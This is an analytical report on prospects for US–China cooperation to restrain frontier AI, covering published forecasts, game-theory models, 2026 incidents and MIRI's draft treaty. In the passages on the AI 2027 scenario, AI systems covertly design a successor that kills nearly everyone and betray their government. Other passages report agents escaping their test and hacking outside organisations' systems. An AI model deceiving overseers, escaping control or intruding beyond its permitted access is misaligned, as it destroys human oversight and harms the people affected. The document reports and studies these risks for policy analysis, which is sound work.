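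In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Each country hands its economy and armed forces over to AI systems and builds up armies of robots. By 2029 the two governments, both advised by AI systems, fear a war and agree to stop the build-up and replace their AI systems with a shared successor, Consensus-1, that is supposed to uphold the treaty. They destroy most existing AI chips, make new ones that reveal tampering, and let each other inspect.

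The treaty ends the arms race but doesn't protect people, because the American and Chinese AI systems have secretly designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops using the suspect system and spends several months building one whose reasoning people can follow. The treaty comes earlier, in July 2028, and looks much the same to the public. Factories switch to making chips that run only permitted AI, and the two countries install them at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out. This time the American system does what its overseers want, but China's secretly betrays the Chinese government in exchange for a share of the resources in distant space. Two years later it sabotages the Communist Party's attempts to put down protests, and the Party falls.

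Neither ending resembles Tegmark's forecast. The governments come together because they fear each other's armies, and they sign a treaty only after both have built superhuman AI. A treaty that late can prevent a war but not a loss of control. A choice that one country made alone the year before determines whether people survive. Enforcement also depends heavily on the AI systems, which is a questionable basis for a treaty if the main worry is whether anyone can trust them.

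The authors said they were trying to predict accurately, not give advice. They wrote the race ending first because they found it the most plausible continuation. They then looked for the likeliest path from the same starting point to a world where people keep control. The slowdown ending is therefore a conditional forecast, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a prediction that a treaty will turn out well.

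In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes that international coordination is "likely required". Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing, and try to slow China down in the meantime.

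Lifland gives no odds that China would agree. "Required" means that the good outcome depends on a deal, which someone could believe while thinking a deal very unlikely. The fallback plan suggests that the group takes the possibility of failure seriously.

### Terms dictated by the winner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects an agreement with China only after the United States has effectively won. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, he dismissed the hope for an international safety treaty as fanciful. He disputes the step on which Tegmark and Hinton rely, from fearing AI to cooperating on it. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also race to build it, because it will understand that AI could bring military dominance and that being a few months behind could mean being behind forever.

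He thinks an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable while the two countries are close in AI capability. If both had promised to stop just short of superintelligence, either could break the promise and be far ahead within months, and each would know the other was considering this.

Aschenbrenner foresees a deal once it is clear that the United States and its allies will decisively win the race to superintelligence. They would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on preventing the technology's spread. Both countries would then apply a standard written by the United States. His account is partly a prediction of China's behavior and partly advice to American leaders.

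The prospects for cooperation depend on the size of the US lead. Aschenbrenner thought it would matter a great deal whether the lead was a year or two or only a month or two, because the United States would need the time to make the technology safe. Most estimates for late 2026 are six to nine months, which is probably too short a lead for China to conclude that it has lost.

Tegmark would answer Aschenbrenner that even the winner of such a race loses control of AI. Aschenbrenner considers control a hard but solvable technical problem. Much of the disagreement over diplomacy comes from this disagreement about control.

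### Deterrence by sabotage

China might also try to sabotage the American effort before it has lost. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China terms partly to prevent such a last attempt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made sabotage central to their forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

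*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a great power would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. It would start with spying, then quietly corrupt the rival's training runs, and if that failed it could attack power stations or bomb data centres. Because each side can expect this, neither can gain by racing to superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the situation between AI powers. It uses MAIM to argue against a secret American crash programme, which would need huge facilities that China could easily find.

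This would restrain both countries without trust or a treaty. It would also give them a shared interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, much as nuclear powers try to keep uranium from them. This shared interest is close to Tegmark's idea of two rivals pressing everyone else to accept the same limits, although Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on threats to produce it.

Nuclear deterrence works because a missile launch is easy to detect and retaliation is certain. With AI, a government would have to notice that its rival was close to superintelligence, agree internally that this was intolerable, and find an attack that would stop the project. Spies could easily overlook progress that came from a better algorithm running in an existing data centre, and a cyberattack might only delay the project. The paper acknowledges some of these weaknesses and recommends that governments tell each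 other in advance what would provoke an attack, and build data centres away from cities.

The forecast is hard to check because successful sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure. If neither country builds superintelligence in the next few years, it could be unclear whether MAIM deterred them or the technical problem was too hard. A clearer test would be whether either government publicly says what kind of project it would attack.

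### Yudkowsky and Soares: a treaty they doubted would come

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, think no lead would be long enough to make superintelligence safe. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they forecast that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, the winner of the race Aschenbrenner describes would gain nothing, and the governments in Hinton's forecast would have no safety method to share.

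They want a worldwide halt. Under the book's proposal, countries would put all large collections of AI chips under international supervision, ban research towards superintelligence, and be ready to use force against a state that continued. Yudkowsky had already called for an indefinite moratorium, with no exceptions for governments or armies, in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. These are proposals, not forecasts, so a failure to adopt them would not count against either person's forecasting record.

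Their actual predictions about governments have been bleak. In *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, posted on April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling AI or even "go out with much of a fight". Readers generally took the pessimism as sincere despite the date. Soares expressed his doubts about warning shots later that year.

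The book leaves more room for hope. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people in the 1950s had good reason to expect a nuclear war, which did not happen partly because the leaders who could have started it knew they would lose too. Tegmark makes a similar argument from self-interest, but he thinks each government will first act alone. Yudkowsky and Soares want a binding agreement with inspections, because they think one country that doesn't share the fear would be enough to kill everyone.

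MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025, which Lifland lists among the deals worth negotiating. MIRI has also begun to look for evidence that China would take part. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) draws on the Bletchley Declaration, China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance and the founding of a Chinese AI safety institute, among other things. Because MIRI is campaigning for a treaty, it has good reason to collect encouraging signs, so the memo is a better guide to what Chinese officials have said than to whether they would sign a treaty.

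### Amodei: from a winning coalition to coordination with China

Dario Amodei has moved further toward a treaty than any of the others, though he has not fully embraced one. The "entente" strategy that Tegmark attacked comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and it ends in a bargain much like Aschenbrenner's. In that bargain, once the coalition of democracies is far enough ahead, even its worst adversaries find that they do better to stop competing and accept a share of AI's benefits.

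He held to this for most of the next two years. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he wrote that democracies must outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe, and he supported controls on chip exports to China. In a policy paper published in May, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028 and argued that the countries in the lead can shape the rules and norms for AI.

In September, Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had started to accelerate its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test that summer. The essay proposes three steps. First, AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.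 Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of increasing ambition in Amodei's plan for China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modeled on the American-Soviet talks that capped missile numbers. Amodei considered an agreement on a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. This is his clearest prediction about cooperation, as the rest of the plan consists of recommendations for governments.

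The New Indian Express piece argues that satellites can count missiles but can't distinguish a data centre where an AI is training its successor from one where it is answering questions about recipes. It also argues that the plan contradicts itself by asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead. Amodei sees no contradiction because he thinks the lead gives democracies room to slow down.

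#### Beijing's reply

Amodei's essay asked Washington to keep its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and said that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. China's commerce ministry also responded, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

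Guo did not reject cooperation, and the ministry said that all parties should work together on AI. The reply is therefore fairly good evidence that China would refuse a joint standard tied to export controls, but weak evidence that it would refuse every joint standard. A preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, summarised by The New Indian Express, reaches a related conclusion using a mathematical model of a two-player race. In one of the model's four situations, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The players can escape this situation if the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect.

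The plan was also unpopular in the White House. Trump made his "sick conspiracy" remark on the day of Guo's reply, and his adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," Sacks said of China's promises, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

In the same article, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but also unnecessary at that stage. Samm Sacks said it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would give their officials political cover to talk. This is a much less ambitious goal than anything Tegmark or Amodei has in mind, and Samm Sacks's view fits what happened at the summit a week later better than David Sacks's objection does.

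#### Can the United States slow down alone?

By the end of November, Amodei was concentrating on American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal rules for AI companies and said little about China. Amodei repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the White House's agreement with Beijing on a hotline for reporting incidents. He also called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

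Calling a pause "infeasible" is a prediction that it won't work, which a serious Chinese offer to stop could prove wrong, while calling it "undesirable" is a judgement that might survive such an offer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks for a plain statement of whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant party. If he would, his opposition to a pause is mostly a forecast about China.

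Lifland objects that Amodei seems to think the United States can make the risk very small by slowing down on its own. Amodei's main domestic proposal is to require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

But the American lead may be more secure than it looks. Chinese developers keep up partly by learning from American models, so they would have less to learn from if American companies released models more slowly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American models so closely. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its companies without a deal with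 China and still stay ahead.

How much a deal matters therefore depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. In September Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and the American lead might cover the lower end of that range. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and no estimate of the lead is close to that long. Someone who shares Amodei's view can treat cooperation with China as useful but not essential, whereas on Lifland's view the whole plan is in trouble without it.

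### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | Date | Outcome expected | Cause expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | July 2025 | Countries share ways to prevent an AI takeover, but don't cooperate on autonomous weapons or cyberattacks | No country wants a takeover |
| Hinton | November 2026 | World leaders other than Trump come to their senses | A disaster such as a worldwide power cut |
| Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues | April 2025 | In a scenario, a treaty in 2028 or 2029, after both countries have superhuman AI | Fear of war, and advice from AI systems |
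| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | No stable treaty during a close race; China later accepts American terms | A decisive American lead |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | March 2025 | Neither country dashes for superintelligence, even without a treaty | The threat of sabotage |
| Yudkowsky | April 2022 | Humanity barely tries to prevent disaster | People do not take the danger seriously enough |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Adversaries give up competing in return for AI's benefits | The lead of a democratic coalition |
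| Amodei | September 2026 | No global pause; more limited coordination is worth attempting | Distrust of China, and the difficulty of checking compliance |

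## Under what conditions would rivals restrain their own AI development?

Tegmark and Aschenbrenner both assume that governments follow their own interests, but Tegmark expects restraint and Aschenbrenner expects a race. A simple game-theory model shows how people can reason the same way and reach opposite conclusions.

### A game with invented numbers

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

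- The country that wins a race gets 10, and the loser gets −10.
- If both hold back, each gets 6, because each can still profit from AI that it controls.
- If anyone loses control of a superintelligence, both get −100.

Let p1 be the chance of losing control if one country races alone, and p2 the chance if both race. A country that races alone gets 10 if it keeps control and −100 if it loses control, so its average payoff is 10 × (1 − p1) − 100 × p1, or 10 − 110 × p1. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the wins and losses cancel out and each country's average payoff is −100 × p2.

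| A country's average payoff | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 6 | −10 − 90 × p1 |
| It races | 10 − 110 × p1 | −100 × p2 |

If a country expects its rival to hold back, its payoff is 6 if it also holds back and 10 − 110 × p1 if it doesn't. Holding back is better once p1 exceeds 4/110, or about 3.6%.

A country that expects its rival to race needs a stronger reason to hold back. Doing so is then better only if 100 × p2 exceeds 10 + 90 × p1. If p1 is 20%, p2 must be above 28%.

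The two conditions differ because a country that holds back alone is still exposed to its rival's accident. It removes only the extra danger of a second racer, and it gives up its own chance of winning. If a second racer adds no danger, so that p2 equals p1, a country facing a racing rival does better to race unless disaster is certain.

Shared fear can therefore make mutual restraint stable without ensuring that it happens. With p1 at 20% and p2 at 25%, both countries will hold back if each expects the other to, and both will race if each expects a race. The more afraid they are, the less they need to trust each other. At those risks, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 14% chance that its rival will do the same. If p1 were 5% and p2 6%, it would need to be 85% sure.

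The size of the prize also matters. If winning were worth 50 and losing −50, p1 would have to exceed 29%, rather than 3.6%, before either country kept to mutual restraint. Aschenbrenner thinks the prize is enormous and the control problem solvable, so he expects a race. Tegmark puts the danger above 90%. With p1 at 90%, a country would hold back whatever its rival did once p2 reached 91%.

### What more detailed models add

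In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a richer model, where two firms can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At moderate risk, both racing and a slower pace are stable, and at high risk only the slower pace is. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder to sustain if the players can hide new capabilities for a while, because a player that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

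*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models states' decisions to race or pause. It assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. By its formulas, if two states are evenly matched and the winner takes all, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if losing control were nearly nine times as bad.

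*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will. It argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself, because anyone who thinks superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces should also think that losing control of it would threaten the state that built it.

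*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result. In its simple game, the chance of a global catastrophe is the same whether one player races or both do. Waiting therefore does not reduce the risk, and even a much worse catastrophe would not deter anyone from going ahead. Restraint depends largely on whether a second racer makes the world more dangerous. It would if close competition made both sides cut corners on safety, but not if the rival were going to build the same system in the same way regardless.

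These models treat the danger as known, but governments act on what their leaders believe. Most proposed conditions for cooperation would work by changing those beliefs, either about the danger or about the other side.

### Leaders who are afraid

In 2023 Oliver Guest, of the research group Rethink Priorities, coined the term "risk awareness moment". It means the point after which some audience, such as senior officials or the public, is so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident, a speech or a slow build-up of evidence could cause it.

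Guest used the idea to study a possible agreement on training standards, which he called CHARTS. It would bar governments and companies from carrying out training runs likely to produce powerful AI with the wrong goals. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, so the rules would rely on rough indicators such as the size of a run. Devices in the chips and inspectors on site would check compliance. Members would also stop AI chips from reaching countries outside the agreement, which resembles the last step in Tegmark's forecast.

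He was about 90% confident that CHARTS would need a risk awareness moment among senior policymakers in at least one of the two countries. One country might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining. He thought the most promising route was for the United States and its allies to agree informally on what they wanted and then negotiate with China.

Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%, meaning talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree on an approach by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. He based both figures on his own judgement because he found no good historical data on how often proposed agreements happen.

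The 40% applies only if policymakers and the public in both countries have already had their risk awareness moments and at least ten experienced people are working mainly on getting the agreement. Someone who gave those conditions a 50% chance, and the talks a 50% chance of finishing in time, would put the overall chance of a treaty at 10%.

For the time from awareness to signature, Guest started with how long countries had taken to negotiate earlier agreements.

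| Type of agreement | Weight | Average negotiating time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| All agreements among several countries since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Those of them that concerned security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

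The weighted average is 4.5 years, or about 3.3 without the nuclear inspection agreements. Guest lowered the 4.5-year figure to four, with a 90% range of two to eight years, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. He also thought it 70% likely that, within six months of signing, CHARTS would be in force or countries would be following most of it informally.

A follow-up study at the Bristol AI Safety Centre estimated at least a 40% chance that four years would be fast enough. It put the chance that American policymakers were already having a risk awareness moment at 44%, and slightly higher for China. If they were not, it estimated a 60% chance of one by 2026.

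The study's answer depended on a slow timetable for AI. It drew on a review of forecasts whose middle estimate was 2045 for AI able to transform the world economy, and its author doubted that such AI was close. That timetable now looks too slow. Even in Guest's fastest case, if leaders in both countries had their risk awareness moment today, they would not sign an agreement until the end of 2028. Tegmark said in July that most heads of AI companies expected AGI before then.

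#### Have leaders reached that point?

The American public is uneasy about the pace of AI development. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, cites a February Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Yet officials in Washington still do not seem open to discussing extreme measures. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

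Bessent was saying that China would race, not that the danger is small. In the game, that belief can lead even a country that fears the danger to race, but the belief may be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, which is some evidence against that claim, though a company's plan is not government policy. If Chinese leaders are not set on a race, better information about their intentions could change American policy more than another warning about the danger would.

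### A visible accident

An accident can frighten leaders in both countries at once, but only if they hear about it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has publicly wondered what would have happened if nobody had disclosed that OpenAI's agent had broken into his company's systems.

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. The Center for American Progress reports that both companies paused training on their new models, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The accidents probably helped bring this about, though the two governments had already agreed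 in May to hold talks on AI. As after Chernobyl, governments have so far agreed on a way to share warnings but have not agreed to limit development.

A hotline can still prevent a disaster caused by a misunderstanding. If a runaway American AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

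#### Claude Mythos

The biggest shock of early 2026 came from a demonstration of AI capability rather than an accident. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold them.

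Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could repair their systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none was Chinese, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. In June the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to the model.

Mythos therefore gave both governments a reason for restraint, because it showed that AI could cause serious harm. It also made winning more valuable, because it showed that the country with the best model could repair its own software first and perhaps attack everyone else's. In the game, a higher p1 favours restraint and a bigger prize favours racing, so a frightening new capability may not change how likely the rivals are to restrain themselves.

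### A narrow subject

Governments may find it easier to agree on one specific danger than on AI as a whole. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons for the policy, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Agreement on a narrow subject can be easy because neither side has to give anything up.

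Siddiqui and colleagues searched more systematically for subjects on which the two countries might agree. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly from 2023 or later, line by line in the original languages. They tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, using a list adapted from one from Georgetown University. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements through discussion. They did not calculate how often they had disagreed, so it is hard to know how reliable the grades are.

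| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lack information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluating models; attacking them to find flaws; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
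| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement between the two countries' documents is on ordinary product quality, rather than the dangers that lead people to call for a treaty. Both sets of documents mention chemical weapons and hacking but treat them differently. A Chinese state think tank's tests, for example, group hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a model should not produce. In the American documents, the concern is how much a model would help someone build a weapon. The American documents also discuss AI escaping human control far more often than the Chinese ones.

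Limits on computing power are among the areas of weak overlap, which hurts the prospects of an agreement like CHARTS that would restrict large training runs.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend official talks on testing for dangerous capabilities and on keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and criminals. They would leave technical standards for commercial products to separate discussions, and limits on computing power to unofficial ones.

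Chinese work on extreme AI risks has grown since April 2024. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for such risks, and that a co-founder of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, Thorbecke reports. But Concordia also found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any model in the past year. Testing for dangerous capabilities is probably a more promising subject now than in 2024, at least among researchers.

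### Domestic rules first

Tegmark expects each country to regulate its own companies before the two press anyone else to do the same. A diplomatic argument for this order is that a government that has not restrained its own companies has little standing to ask its rival to do so.

Before the September talks, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV wrote that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it must first prove that they worked on its own companies. The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has already done much of this. By September, the federal government was restricting the release of some American models under an unpublished framework that exempted open-weight Chinese ones, and Illinois had passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier models from 2028. But the federal framework can do little to reassure Beijing, because Chinese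 officials cannot see what it requires.

Acting first can also be dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that slows down while its rival keeps racing. In the model, some domestic safety rules, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, make the leader's own programme safer but raise the total danger to the world. They slow the leader most in the late stages, when AI is becoming most capable, which gives the rival time to catch up and run an equally dangerous programme. Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario, so they show that this could happen, not how likely it is. If the model is right, Tegmark's sequence is safest when the second country follows quickly.

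### The size of the technological lead

People disagree about whether a large American lead helps or hurts cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if the two countries are about even, they should race less.

The model from Roussel and colleagues suggests that a lead makes the country ahead more willing to pause and the country behind more tempted to cheat. A leader that expects to win anyway gives up little by pausing, but racing while the leader pauses may be the other country's best chance to overtake. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, the formulas imply that the country behind will join a pause only if losing control is at least about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good.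 When the two are level, the threshold is 1.6 times.

Parity is also a problem because it gives each side less time to react if the other cheats. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, since it could learn less from the leader as the gap closed. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A moderate lead might therefore make an agreement easier than a very large lead or none would, though neither model tests this directly.

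In 2026 the American lead was probably moderate; most estimates put it at six to nine months. A lead of that size may have made talks easier, as Chan thinks, but it did not make the United States more willing to slow down. In November, Bessent called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times.

### Separation from trade and chip disputes

The first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, failed partly because the delegations came to discuss different things. The Americans sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, Singer writes. He rejects any exchange of "chips for safety".

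Chinese officials, by contrast, worry that safety talks are a means of containment. Before the September talks, the account linked to CCTV warned that they could become another attempt to hold back China's technology. It called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition. Thorbecke reports that in July Xi had criticised "overstretching the national security concept".

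The suspicion that safety talks could be used to limit Chinese AI has some basis. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants export controls that keep the American lead as large as possible. He also wants safety agreements that would likely place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, say the talks should not become a way to limit what Chinese models can do.

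Events in 2026 suggest that rivals can reach small agreements on AI without strictly separating them from trade disputes. The September summit that produced the incident channel also extended a trade truce by two months and included Chinese promises to buy American coal, according to Wu. In November, Washington tightened its chip restrictions the same week the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions. But neither agreement limited how either country builds AI, and China might insist on relief from chip controls before accepting such a limit.

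Keeping chips out of the talks also makes it harder for one frightened country to win over the other in the way Guest imagined. If American leaders became frightened before Chinese leaders did, chips would be the obvious thing to offer. Refusing to bargain over them keeps the talks from becoming a trade negotiation, but then each country probably has to become frightened on its own.

### Exchanging information or accepting limits

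Two proposals from July 2026 describe ways to make progress without bargaining. In one of them, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". He expects each country to make the most important decisions domestically, out of national interest. The two governments would share ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities and would explain their own rules to each other. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus. He thinks detailed conversation can show officials whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, and he does not ask them to trust each other's promises.

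A test for a dangerous ability can also teach people how to build it. Sheehan would share methods that add much more safety than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want experts from both governments to meet regularly and exchange technical knowledge, without negotiating, on a short list of problems such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict its open-weight models. The talks would not aim at shared norms either, though MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines might come up once the two sides have built some trust.

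Others want the talks to lead to limits. McGuire favours constraints on both countries, and the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two countries define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to begin defining which threats would justify slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan summarises, goes much further. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

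Exchanging information and accepting limits would affect the game differently. Better safety methods lower both p1 and p2, which makes the world safer whether or not the countries race, but they could also weaken the case for restraint. If shared research brought p1 down from 20% to 3%, each country would do better to race even if it knew that its rival would hold back. That would be better than racing at the original risk, but it would not lead to a moratorium. Limits change what each country expects its rival to do, and a country that can see its rival keeping to them has less reason to race. Limits depend on verification, which the exchanges that Carnegie and Brookings propose could largely avoid.

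For now, the two governments are much closer to accepting an exchange of information than an arms control treaty. In November, Bessent said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, while Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. If Guest is right that even frightened governments need about four years to reach a binding agreement, the two countries would have to start preparing one well before they were sure they needed it.

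## Could a joint standard be verified and enforced on other countries?

A binding agreement would need ways to catch members that cheat and deal with countries that refuse to join. The last step of Tegmark's forecast, a moratorium covering the rest of the world, depends on both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

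### How MIRI's draft would work

The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the Council would keep a register of AI chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. Other countries could join the treaty without getting a vote on the Council. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

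The draft limits training by the number of calculations it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve a training run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Models that already exist may receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

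DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover models that companies had already built. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can tell in advance how much training will produce a dangerous model, and because improving methods keep producing more capable models with the same amount of computation.

Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. The draft counts chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Within 120 days, every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small undeclared group could not easily break the ban. Inspectors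 would also follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would stay at the declared facilities, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the chips would be switched off. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. As written, this rule would let China and the United States each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host no right to refuse, although no country has ever used its challenge procedure.

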